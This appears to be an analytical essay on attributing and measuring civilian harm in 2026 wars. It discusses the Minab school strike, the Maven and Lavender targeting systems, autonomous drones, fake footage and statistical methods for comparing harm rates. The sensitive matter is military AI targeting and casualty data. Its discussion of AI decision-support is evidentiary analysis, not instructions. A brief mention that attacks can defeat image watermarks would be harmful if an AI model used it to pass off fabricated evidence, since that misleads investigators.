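American and Israeli forces both struck Iran during the same weeks in 2026, with no boundary such as a river between the areas they attacked. Israel's air force uses many American-made bombs, so a tail fin found in the rubble may show which factory made the bomb but not which air force dropped it.

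Lamerd should be one of the easier attacks to attribute, because the PrSM is an American weapon that had not been used in combat before. Spreading Justice's *Nearly 1,500 Iranian civilians killed in U.S., Israeli strikes, report says* cites Pentagon officials as saying that US forces concentrated on southern Iran early in the war, which also fits a US strike. But Israel also denied striking the city, according to Wikipedia's *2026 Lamerd sports hall attack*, so neither ally accepts responsibility. Without the footage of the missile, outsiders would have had little evidence besides the location.

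Investigators often deal with this by reporting the attacks together. *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (Connet, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 130 incidents and 1,443 civilian deaths from American and Israeli strikes combined between 28 February and 23 March. Amnesty International USA's *USA/Israel/Iran* (2026) attributes three deadly attacks on Tehran to the "U.S.-Israeli coalition". Amnesty showed what had happened to the neighbourhoods using evidence that, according to Common Dreams, included satellite imagery, 60 verified videos and statements by officials.

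Airwars published findings on 1,000 incidents across 14 countries from the 40-day war. Its *Iran* page listed 210 incidents in early December 2026, some from after the ceasefire. When no source names an attacker, researchers mark responsibility as "contested" and list Iran, Israel and the United States as possibilities, according to Airwars' *Tracking and researching attacks at sea in the US, Israel, Iran war* (2026). In July 2026, responsibility was contested for 1,793 of the 14,130 incidents in Airwars' archive, about 13 percent.

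A joint total is enough to show how many civilians the campaign killed, but not whether American or Israeli targeting was more careful. Guessing which country carried out the doubtful strikes would be worse, since the guesses could easily decide the result. The simplest remedy would be for either government to publish the times and places of its own strikes.

### Places nobody can reach

Most of these methods need someone on the ground with a phone and a signal. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, point out that attacks on telecommunications leave civilians unable to report what is happening to them. In Kherson, Russian drones hit internet antennas. A government that cuts off the internet to control its own people has a similar effect, and may hide evidence of enemy attacks on them.

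Attacks in short air campaigns are especially difficult to document. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* describes how limited access, fragmented reporting and political sensitivity hindered casualty counts during the 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran. Some evidence turns up later, when people get back online or leave the country, so Airwars keeps its records open to revision.

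A network of contacts inside the country can fill part of the gap. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* presents a report by Human Rights Activists in Iran, which used open sources and such a network to document 6,324 incidents during the 2026 war. The organisation says its account is incomplete. The contacts can go where foreign investigators cannot, but their safety may depend on anonymity, which makes their reports harder for others to check.

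Careful recorders can also reach very different figures. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026), by a Kurdish human rights organisation, puts civilians at 13.5 percent of the dead. According to NIAC, HRANA counted 3,636 deaths, of which 1,701, or about 47 percent, were civilians. Hengaw counted twice as many deaths as HRANA but far fewer civilian ones, so missed attacks alone can't explain the difference. The two groups must also have identified different people or classified them differently. An outsider could make the same bombing campaign look careful or reckless by choosing which count to cite.

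### Faked footage

Generative AI has made convincing fake videos easy to make. Two technical defences are available. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record of a file's origin, known as provenance data, and the maker of an image generator can hide a watermark in everything the generator produces. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) finds that neither is enough alone. A screen capture or an upload to a social platform can strip out the provenance data, and published attacks can push the detection rate of leading image watermarks below 50 percent. A video of a strike has often passed through several phones and channels before an investigator sees it, so missing provenance data is weak evidence that the video is fake.

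Even with a very good detector of fake videos, how far a result can be trusted depends on where the video came from. Suppose a detector passes 99 percent of genuine videos and 1 percent of fakes. An anonymous account posts 10,000 videos, of which only 100 are genuine. The detector passes 99 of the genuine videos and 99 of the 9,900 fakes, so a video that passes is as likely to be fake as real. If half the account's videos were genuine, a video that passed would be 99 percent likely to be real.

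Independent evidence is the better protection against fake videos. Geolocation alone is not enough, because a forger can copy a real street. It is much harder to fake a hole in a roof that a satellite photographs the next morning, or a victim whom investigators can meet and whose hospital has records of the injury. The Kherson commission identified and interviewed people who appeared in the drone videos, which is more convincing than any detector's score.

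A fake picture also doesn't prove that an attack was invented. EconoTimes' *Airwars Lists 21 to 23 Civilian Deaths in Disputed Iran Strike* (2026) illustrates the Lamerd strike with an image of a damaged building near the sports hall. The caption says that damage "is visible" there but also labels the image as AI-generated. A reader who noticed only that the image was fake might conclude that the strike was invented, although real footage of it exists and Airwars has recorded at least 21 deaths.

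## Finding out whether AI played a part in an attack

Investigators have a much better chance of detecting AI in attacks by autonomous weapons, although decision-support systems probably influence more attacks. A drone that chose its own target may leave a processor, a camera and some software in its wreckage. A decision-support system leaves nothing at the site because it runs on a distant server and only produces a recommendation, and the damage looks the same whether a program, an informer or an analyst suggested the target.

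Recovered hardware is a poor way to compare how much AI two armies use, because AI in cheap drones leaves evidence across the battlefield while AI kept at headquarters leaves none there.

### What a recovered drone can reveal

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service publicly described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone carried a Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small processor also used in civilian robots. The drone also had a camera, a storage drive and a single satellite-navigation module, and the service thought the drone probably navigated by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

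The processor shows that the V2U could run image-recognition software in flight, but not what the software was for. The same hardware could guide the drone when jamming blocks satellite signals, keep it pointed at a lorry that an operator has picked, or find and attack a lorry without an operator picking it. Only the last use would make the V2U an autonomous weapon.

A drone's radio equipment can help show whether a person chose the target. A remote pilot can't choose a moving target without seeing it, so a drone that hit a moving lorry but couldn't send back video must have found it some other way. If the drone hit a building, someone might have loaded the coordinates before launch. A drone with a video link is harder to interpret, because the hardware doesn't show whether anyone was watching.

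The best evidence is on the drone's drive, if it survives and engineers can read it. The drive may hold the recognition model, a list of the objects the model looks for and a flight log. Engineers could then run the model on thousands of photographs and measure how often it mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle. Outsiders rarely get so close to testing an adversary's software. But an exploding warhead destroys much of this evidence, so the most useful drones tend to be the ones that crashed or failed to explode. The manufacturer may also have changed the software since.

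Ukraine is at war with Russia and chooses which findings to publish. Other engineers can check a photograph of a circuit board fairly easily, but they would need the files to check a claim about what the software does. Even a complete flight log wouldn't be enough to determine whether an attack was lawful. That depends partly on whether the commander sent the drone over a trench line or a village, and on what the commander knew about the people there.

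### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 many news outlets reported that a drone had hunted people in Libya without human orders, perhaps for the first time. Their source was the UN Panel of Experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya, which had described fighting in 2020 in which the government in Tripoli drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish loitering munition, had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

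The panel had good evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya, including photographs of wreckage. That was enough for its purpose, since supplying them breached the embargo. But the panel did not identify a particular attack by a Kargu-2, name a victim or explain how it knew which mode the drones had been in. The drones' ability to attack without a data link does not show that they did so. The word "or" in the panel's sentence also leaves open the possibility that ordinary remotely piloted drones did all the hunting.

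STM, the manufacturer, had advertised the Kargu's autonomous features. After the news stories, its chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Both statements served the company's interests at the time, so both are weak evidence. Data from the drone's memory or the operator's control station might have shown whether the drone attacked autonomously. So might proof that jamming had cut every radio link in the area during an attack, since nobody could then have been steering the drone. The panel published no such evidence, so it did not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone autonomously in Libya, though one may have.

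### Contracts, statements and the pace of strikes

Outsiders studying decision-support systems usually have to start from paperwork. In May 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir, an American software company, a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, the software at the centre of Project Maven. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. Such a contract shows who bought the software and roughly when, but not who opened it on a given night or whether they used it to pick targets or to track their own supplies.

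Contracts can also provide some evidence of AI use by more secretive armies. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 AI-related contracts among about 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. But an army that buys in secret, or writes its own software, will appear to use less AI than it does.

Officials sometimes confirm the use of AI. Hegseth and Cooper both did so during the Iran war, so there is little doubt that American forces used it in the campaign. But the phrase "every tool of AI" doesn't identify a specific tool or target. US forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes on the first day, so a remark about the whole campaign is very weak evidence about any one strike. Officials may also exaggerate, because a reputation for advanced AI can help deter an enemy.

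A fast pace of strikes does not prove that an army used AI, because an army can also strike quickly by working through a list of targets that took years to compile. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli pilots destroyed most of Egypt's air force within a few hours, and people had done all of the target planning. Many people treat a fast pace as a sign of AI, and they have some reason to. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded Israel's military until January 2023, told Ynet that a machine now produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where the army had once produced 50 a year.

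The pace of an attack doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets either, unless one knows how many people were checking. Fifty teams working around the clock to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 72 minutes for each, while five teams would have about seven. If the teams had approved most of the targets a month earlier, neither figure would be a good estimate of the time they spent on each.

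A fast pace of strikes is weakest as evidence of AI use on the opening day, when an attacker relies most on target lists prepared in advance. It is better evidence once those lists have run out and new targets keep appearing. US forces said they had struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks of the Iran war, or about 430 a day. Some of those targets were presumably new, since missile launchers move.

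### Lavender and the officers who described it

Leaks can supply details that contracts and briefings leave out. On 3 April 2024, two Israeli news sites, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published Yuval Abraham's account of the AI system Lavender, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said that early in the war, approving a target took about 20 seconds, mostly to check that the target was a man. The army had reviewed a sample of several hundred names and judged Lavender right about 90 percent of the time. The officers said the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

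If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer working eight hours a day could have approved all 37,000 names in 26 days. The 37,000 figure is a count of names on a list, not of attacks.

The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It said that what the reporters called Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

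Other evidence supports parts of the officers' account. In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, the head of data science in Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find members of armed groups by their similarity to known members. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In April 2025, the newspaper reported that Israel had trained Lavender on data about confirmed Hamas members and used it to help choose targets early in the war.

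Lavender therefore probably used machine learning to pick out people, and for a time the army probably accepted up to about 20 civilian deaths in many strikes. The claims about 20-second reviews, 37,000 names and 90 percent accuracy still depend mainly on the original six officers. They are more credible because they described work they knew at first hand and admitted things that reflected badly on themselves. But officers who served together may repeat the same office gossip, so their six accounts are weaker evidence than those of six independent witnesses.

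The officers' account and the army's denial are also more compatible than they seem. A database can sort people by a score that a program has calculated, and an analyst can examine a name "independently" in 20 seconds. The two sides disagree largely about how much checking took place, and the army's logs would be the best way to find out. Even if the officers were right about everything, nobody could tell from inspecting a bombed flat whether Lavender had marked the person who lived there or a neighbour had informed on them.

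Leaks are a poor basis for ranking armies because they mostly come from countries where soldiers can talk to reporters and reporters can publish what they hear. Outsiders have learned far more from leaks about Israeli and American targeting than about Russian, Chinese or Iranian targeting. A ranking based on leaks alone will make the armies whose soldiers talk to reporters look worst.

### Who fired at the school in Minab

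Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab on 28 February 2026. In less than two weeks, outsiders had worked out who fired them. Nine months later, almost everything they know about the part AI played still comes from unnamed officials.

At first nobody claimed the attack. On 7 March Human Rights Watch (2026) quoted an Israeli military spokesperson as "not aware" of Israeli strikes in the area. Donald Trump blamed Iran the same day, calling its munitions very inaccurate. On 8 March a video of a missile hitting a building near the school appeared on social media. Eight munitions experts thought the missile looked like a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Trump suggested the next day that Iran might have Tomahawks too, but The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid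 website and yearslong online presence* pointed out that no US official had offered evidence for this.

The missile in the video hit the naval base next to the school, so investigators still had to connect it to the school. Satellite images helped by showing at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included both the base and the school. The blogger dolos noted in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* that the missile had landed in the middle of the school building and that buildings on the base had very similar damage. A stray missile would be unlikely to hit the exact centre of a building, and a mistyped coordinate would hardly ever send one there. Most likely someone had aimed at the school believing it was part of the base.

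On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike (cited in Human Rights Watch 2026). Earlier leaks had suggested the same, but even without them outsiders could identify the missile and tell which country in the war used it. Amnesty International UK also attributes the strike to the United States. Its researchers used more than 30 satellite images, 28 videos and 30 photographs, some showing missile fragments, and interviewed three people outside Iran who knew about Minab, the school and the attack.

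### Why the school was on the target list

The first explanation of the mistake came from the same leak. According to Middle East Eye's summary of the Times report, officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Outsiders could check part of this. Amnesty International (2026) found that the compound next door belonged to a missile brigade of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the compound's walls, and by October 2016 a wall separated the two. If the American file still treated the school as part of the base, it was more than nine years out of date. The images and the school's own website show that the US could have known the school was separate, but they can't show what was in the American file.

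Accounts of what the planners believed do not quite match. Two people told The Washington Post that US intelligence had labelled the building a factory or an arms depot. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the US had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report. Both accounts could be true if planners wanted to kill a commander at the base and took the list of its buildings from an old file. But they could also describe different mistakes, either a failure to update a file or a failure to check the source of a bad tip about a commander.

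On 7 July CNN reported that officials had ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence. By September there was also the report that an analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. If that is right, the American intelligence services had the correct information for more than six years, but nobody reclassified the school.

### What Maven may have done

Officials played down AI's role in March, but on 18 September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon inquiry, listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Some writers oversimplified this. Erfan (2026) blamed AI in the headline of a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but also listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts in the text.

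Maven reportedly recommended the site as a target. It could have done so without any software error, because a program that ranks known military sites can recommend a school if its data lists the school as a military building. Staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old information. If they skipped a check for that reason, the error was theirs or that of whoever trained them. The software would have been in error if it had classified an image of the school as a barracks, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

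So the officials who spoke in March and those who spoke in September may both have been right. The software could have worked as designed while the staff relied on it too much. But both groups were anonymous and may have had reasons of their own for what they said, since blaming AI can draw attention away from commanders and saying it wasn't at fault can protect an expensive programme.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also said that Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, and that this left less time to compile targets. An army without AI would have faced the same time pressure, though it might have responded by attacking fewer targets.

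### What the UN mission found

The UN mission published its report, A/HRC/63/61, on 17 September. Its investigators interviewed 73 people for the whole report, much of which concerns Iran's crackdown on protesters. They found that two missiles had hit the school a short time apart, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). After the first hit the lower floor, children went upstairs, where the second hit them. The mission ruled out a stray missile and concluded that the school "was the intended point of impact". Hegseth had said on 10 March that Iran fired missiles from schools, but the mission found no evidence that anyone had used this school for military purposes.

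Press reports have described the mission's legal conclusion in different ways. According to the UN statement quoted in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. It did not find that American forces had set out to kill children.

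In law, an attack is "indiscriminate" if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, so the word can apply even to missiles that hit exactly the building their operators had chosen. The mission found that US forces had failed to confirm that the school was a military objective, and had gone ahead while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". An article in Lawfare had already urged American investigators to consider whether such recklessness could amount to a war crime. Lawyers disagree about this. The ICTY judges in the Galić case accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, whereas the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

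The mission put the death toll at the school at 156 or more. Gulf News reports at least 178 deaths in the two American strikes the mission examined, including 22 in Lamerd, which leaves the same figure for the school. About 120 of the dead in Minab were children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Other counts are higher, with at least 165 in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, 168 from Iranian state media, and at least 175 in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). The Just Security and Asser Institute figures date from March, when the authorities were still identifying remains.

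White House spokesperson Anna Kelly responded with a comparative claim, saying that "the only party in this conflict that has committed war crimes" was the Iranian regime. The State Department dismissed the report on the grounds that it came from the Human Rights Council, which the US had left. Neither response addressed the evidence about the missiles or the school.

The mission's legal finding does not depend on whether AI was used, because an officer who orders a strike despite knowing of a substantial risk is reckless whether the address came from Maven or from paper records.

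### Software, database or people

One way to divide the blame for Minab is to ask, for each failure, whether the missiles would still have hit the school without it. If the database had been correct, they almost certainly would not have, because Maven would have had no reason to recommend the building. They also would not have hit it if one officer had looked at a recent satellite image and acted on what it showed.

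The officers might well have hit it without Maven, since they would have been working from the same data. In May 1999 American bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a target chosen without AI, and killed three people. US officials said that planners had mistaken the building for an arms agency's headquarters, and that their databases still had the embassy at its old address. China has never accepted that this was an accident.

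On the evidence so far, Minab looks mainly like a database failure that people didn't catch. AI may have made it more likely, either because staff assumed that Maven was checking the age of the data or because Maven let them process so many targets that none got much attention. Maven's logs could change this assessment considerably. The software deserves much more of the blame if it showed the school as a recently verified target, but an officer does if the software showed a warning and the officer clicked past it.

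Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Although using more AI is a slightly odd response to relying on it too much, a program that compared the date of a target file with newer satellite images could probably have caught this particular error, provided that someone acted on the result.

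The Pentagon's inquiry could answer many of these questions, but the Pentagon has not published any findings. The inquiry began in March, and investigators have interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 1 July, 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) described the Trump administration as silent about the strike. On 13 July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the findings made public. On 9 November, six days after the midterm elections, the Pentagon still said the investigation was ongoing.

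If the Pentagon publishes only a summary that names a cause, outsiders will still have to rely on an official's word. To judge Maven's part for themselves, they would need to see what the program displayed about the school, the age it displayed for the data, and how long the officer took to approve the target.

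## Comparing rates of civilian harm

Outsiders rarely learn whether AI played a part in a particular attack, but they can count the civilian harm across hundreds of attacks. If one army's strikes harm civilians less often than another's, its targeting may well be better. However, there are several ways to calculate the rate of harm, and the choice can change which army appears to do better.

### Four measures of harm

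| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Who has the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths per strike | Civilian deaths | All strikes | Monitors and health ministries count deaths; the attacker counts strikes |
| Share of strikes that harm civilians | Strikes that killed or injured a civilian | All strikes | Monitors find many of the harmful strikes; usually only the attacker knows about the rest |
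| Ratio of civilian to combatant deaths | Civilian deaths | Combatant deaths | The attacker estimates the fighters it killed; their own side knows more but seldom publishes it |
| Share of women and children among the dead | Women and children killed | All deaths | Health ministries, hospitals and monitors |

In 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis in Yemen for seven weeks. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports more than 1,000 strikes and at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. That is about 0.22 deaths per strike. If each incident was a single strike, about 3 percent of strikes harmed civilians. The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 80 civilians at a port and 68 at a detention centre. Without those two attacks, deaths per strike would fall by about two-thirds, but the share of strikes that harmed civilians would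 barely change. Deaths per strike can therefore depend heavily on one or two attacks. The share of harmful strikes is less sensitive to them, but it counts a strike that injures one person the same as a strike that kills 80.

The word "strike" has no standard meaning either, and an army that counts each bomb as a strike will seem to kill fewer civilians per strike than one that counts each mission. According to New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes*, US Africa Command counted an operation in Somalia on 1 February 2025 as one strike, although the command's press release used the plural "airstrikes". Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted targets in the Iran war, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

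A rate per strike also leaves out the number of strikes, which matters because armies often adopt AI to find more targets. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes a year and harms civilians in 10 percent of them. If it then buys software that halves the rate but triples the number of strikes, the number that harm civilians rises from 100 to 150. IHL applies to each attack separately, so the lower rate is better evidence of compliance than the higher total, even though civilians are worse off overall.

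The share of women and children among the dead is a popular measure because it requires no strike count and no decision about who was a fighter. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis*, a study of Gaza in October 2023, rejects it as a stand-in for the share of civilians because it implies that every man was a militant. Suppose 1,000 people die, of whom 400 are children, 250 are women and 350 are men. Counting only women and children gives 650 civilians. If civilian men die about as often as women, about 250 of the men were civilians too, which brings the total to about 900. But civilian men may die more often than women because they go out to look for food or dig for survivors, and the total would then be higher still.

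### Easy strikes and hard ones

Suppose Force A fights mostly in open country and Force B mostly in cities. The table gives the number of strikes that harmed civilians.

| | Rural strikes | Urban strikes | All strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force A | 18 of 900 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |
| Force B | 2 of 200 (1%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 162 of 1,000 (16.2%) |

B has a lower rate of civilian harm than A in both the countryside and the city, yet its overall rate is more than three times A's because B carries out most of its strikes in cities. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Analysts can correct for it by comparing the forces within each setting, or by calculating what each overall rate would be with the same mix of strikes. If each force carried out 500 rural strikes and 500 urban ones, A's overall rate would be 16 percent and B's 10.5 percent.

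This correction requires knowing how many strikes each force carried out in each setting, including those that harmed nobody. Monitors rarely hear about a missile that destroys an empty truck in the desert, so they depend on the attacker for the total number of strikes.

Setting is one of several confounders, which are factors other than AI that could explain a difference in civilian harm. Others are the size of the bombs, the rules of engagement, whether residents had time to leave and whether the enemy was hiding among them. McAvoy and colleagues list causes of harm in six recent conflicts, including overly broad ideas of what counts as a military objective and deliberate attacks on civilians. After the Minab strike, a Lawfare article argued that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was at fault, whether or not that process involved AI.

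### Harm that nobody records

Suppose one force harms civilians in 10 percent of its strikes, and monitors document 80 percent of those cases. Its adversary harms civilians in 20 percent of its strikes but cuts off the internet in the places it bombs, so monitors document only 30 percent of those cases. The published rates would be 8 percent for the first force and 6 percent for the adversary, so the adversary would appear to harm civilians less often even though its actual rate is twice as high.

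Real differences in recording can be larger than this, even within one military. According to Airwars, the United States has acknowledged more than a third of the casualties alleged in the Battle of Mosul, but only 3 percent of the most conservative estimates for Deir Ezzor in eastern Syria. The US-led coalition acknowledged killing 1,417 civilians in the whole war against Islamic State (ISIS), while Airwars estimated at least 8,300 deaths.

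Most militaries don't publish figures on the civilians they harm. Airwars describes the United States as one of the only countries whose military reports publicly on the human toll of its operations, and even American reporting is patchy. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia. Its internal documents, obtained by The Intercept (2020), tracked allegations of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025. The command still announces its strikes there, 106 so far in 2026, but outsiders have no official casualty count from which to calculate a rate of harm per strike.

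Britain has a similar gap in its records. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) says the defence ministry's failure to record civilian harm is a concern for its plans to use AI in targeting. For years Britain acknowledged only one civilian death from its bombing of ISIS in Iraq and Syria. A military that doesn't record civilian harm can't know its own rate, so it can't show that AI has lowered it.

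Some militaries record civilian harm but keep the records secret. The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East. In one case from 2015, American forces watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object," which was actually a child, into a building in Ramadi, Iraq, and then bombed the building.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many deaths nobody recorded by comparing lists that different people compiled. Suppose a hospital has the names of 200 dead, neighbours have collected 150 names, and 100 names appear on both lists. The hospital's list includes 100 of the neighbours' 150 names, or two-thirds. If it also includes two-thirds of all the deaths, there were 300 deaths. The two lists together contain 250 names, so about 50 of the dead are on neither.

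This method works only if appearing on one list doesn't change a person's chance of appearing on the other. When a bomb buries a whole family, there may be no body for the hospital and no relative to post a name, and the estimate will be too low. It will be too high if the neighbours mainly write down people who never reached the hospital. A third list lets researchers estimate some of these dependencies.

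In The Lancet in January 2025, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated that 64,260 people in Gaza had died from injuries by the end of June 2024, when the health ministry's count was 37,877. They based the estimate on the overlap between hospital records, an online survey and social media obituaries. Airwars did a simpler check on the first 17 days of the war and found that 75 percent of the civilian names it had collected online were also on the ministry's list. If the two sources were independent, the ministry's list was missing about a quarter of the dead.

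The method requires names, which are often unavailable. Airwars says that only 4 percent of victims in Mosul were publicly identified, compared with 90 percent in Gaza. The method also cannot show which of the missing people were civilians.

### How many strikes a comparison needs

Even with perfect records, small differences are hard to tell from luck. Suppose one force harms civilians in 5 percent of its strikes and another in 4 percent. An analyst might want an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, using a test that gives a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when there is no difference. The number of strikes needed from each side is approximately

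(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, large differences take far fewer strikes to detect. About 200 strikes per side would be enough to tell a rate of 20 percent from a rate of 10 percent.

The American campaign in Iran was large enough for the harder test, if all its records were available. But the formula assumes that each strike is independent evidence. One outdated database can cause several bad strikes in a night, and the analyst then needs a larger sample of strikes. A larger sample also doesn't correct for a confounder or a gap in the records. If monitors hear about only 30 percent of the harm, a rate estimated from 10,000 strikes will be precise but much too low.

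### The case that Gaza compares well

The Gaza war has produced the longest public argument about these measures, mostly over the ratio of civilian to combatant deaths. In December 2023 an Israeli military spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, said that Israel had killed two civilians for every militant, and called this "tremendously positive". In May 2024 Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, said the ratio was closer to 1:1.

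John Spencer, who chairs urban warfare studies at West Point's Modern War Institute, made a fuller case in Newsweek in 2024. He took the Gaza health ministry's total of 31,000 deaths and subtracted the 13,000 fighters the Israeli army said it had killed. That leaves 18,000 civilians, or about 1.4 per fighter, which Spencer rounded to 1.5. For the Battle of Mosul, where American-backed forces drove out ISIS in 2016 and 2017, he gave 10,000 civilians and 4,000 fighters, a ratio of 2.5. He also listed Israel's precautions, including more than 70,000 phone calls and 13 million text messages telling people to leave. These precautions would count in Israel's favour even if the ratio were wrong.

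Mosul is a poor benchmark because estimates of its death toll also vary. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, December 8, 2023* (2023), a post on a military history blog, puts the ISIS dead at about 10,000, which would lower the ratio of civilians to fighters killed to 1:1. The 10,000 civilians include many whom ISIS killed. The Associated Press estimated in December 2017 that 9,000 to 11,000 civilians had died in the battle, and traced at least 3,200 of the deaths to Iraqi and coalition bombardment. Depending on the figures used, the attackers killed between 0.3 and 2.5 civilians per fighter.

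The two battles also differed in kind. In Iraq, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a military affairs magazine, the coalition fought beside local forces in support of the country's own government and treated civilian attitudes as decisive. According to another article in the magazine, strikes there that caused avoidable civilian harm routinely led to investigations and to commanders losing their authority to strike.

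### What Airwars found

Airwars compared the first weeks of the war in Gaza with its own records of other wars, which it compiled by the same method. It counted at least 5,139 civilian deaths in Gaza in 25 days. The deadliest month for civilians it had previously recorded was March 2017 in Iraq, with at least 1,470 deaths.

Deaths per month mainly measure how intense a war is. Israel said it dropped 6,000 bombs in the first week, or more than 850 a day, while the coalition dropped 500 on its busiest known day in the battle for Raqqa in Syria. An army that bombs more will kill more civilians in a month even if it chooses each target just as carefully.

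Harm per incident is a somewhat better guide to how much care a military takes, and the gap between Gaza and Mosul is smaller on that measure. More than a third of the fatal incidents in Gaza killed at least ten civilians, compared with just under a third in Iraq in March 2017. An analysis on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, put deaths per airstrike in Gaza at about half the level of Aleppo and Mosul, though well above earlier Israeli operations in Gaza. It suggested that many of the dead might still be uncounted, or that Israeli strikes might be more targeted than Russian and Syrian ones in Syria.

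Children made up at least 36 percent of those killed in Gaza whose ages Airwars could identify, against 25 percent in Raqqa and less than 9 percent in Mosul. The Mosul figure is probably far too low, because so few victims there were identified by name or age. Airwars explains that extended families in Gaza had gathered in whichever home seemed safest, so a single bomb often killed many children. This helps explain the deaths but doesn't excuse an attacker who knew that families were sheltering together.

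Airwars leaves out strikes that killed only militants, so nobody can use its data to calculate the ratio of civilian to militant deaths for the war. *Airwars finds Israel killed over 5000 civilians in Gaza in October 2023* (DeCamp, 2024) divides 5,139 civilian deaths by 60 possible militant deaths in the same incidents and gets about 85 to 1. The result would be the same even if Israel had also killed 5,000 fighters in strikes that harmed no civilians.

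### The army's own list of dead fighters

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the database named 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. The health ministry's death toll was then 53,000. If everyone else killed was a civilian, civilians made up 83 percent of the dead, or about five civilians for each fighter.

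The army confirmed that the database exists. In its first response to the reporters, it did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later it asked to "rephrase" its response and said that the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems. It did not explain why or offer different figures.

Almost all of the disagreement about the ratio comes from the number of fighters killed. The army's Southern Command earlier estimated 17,000, which would give about two civilians per fighter among the same 53,000 dead. In June 2025, an Israeli think tank cited military sources who put the number at 23,000, which would give 1.3 civilians per fighter.

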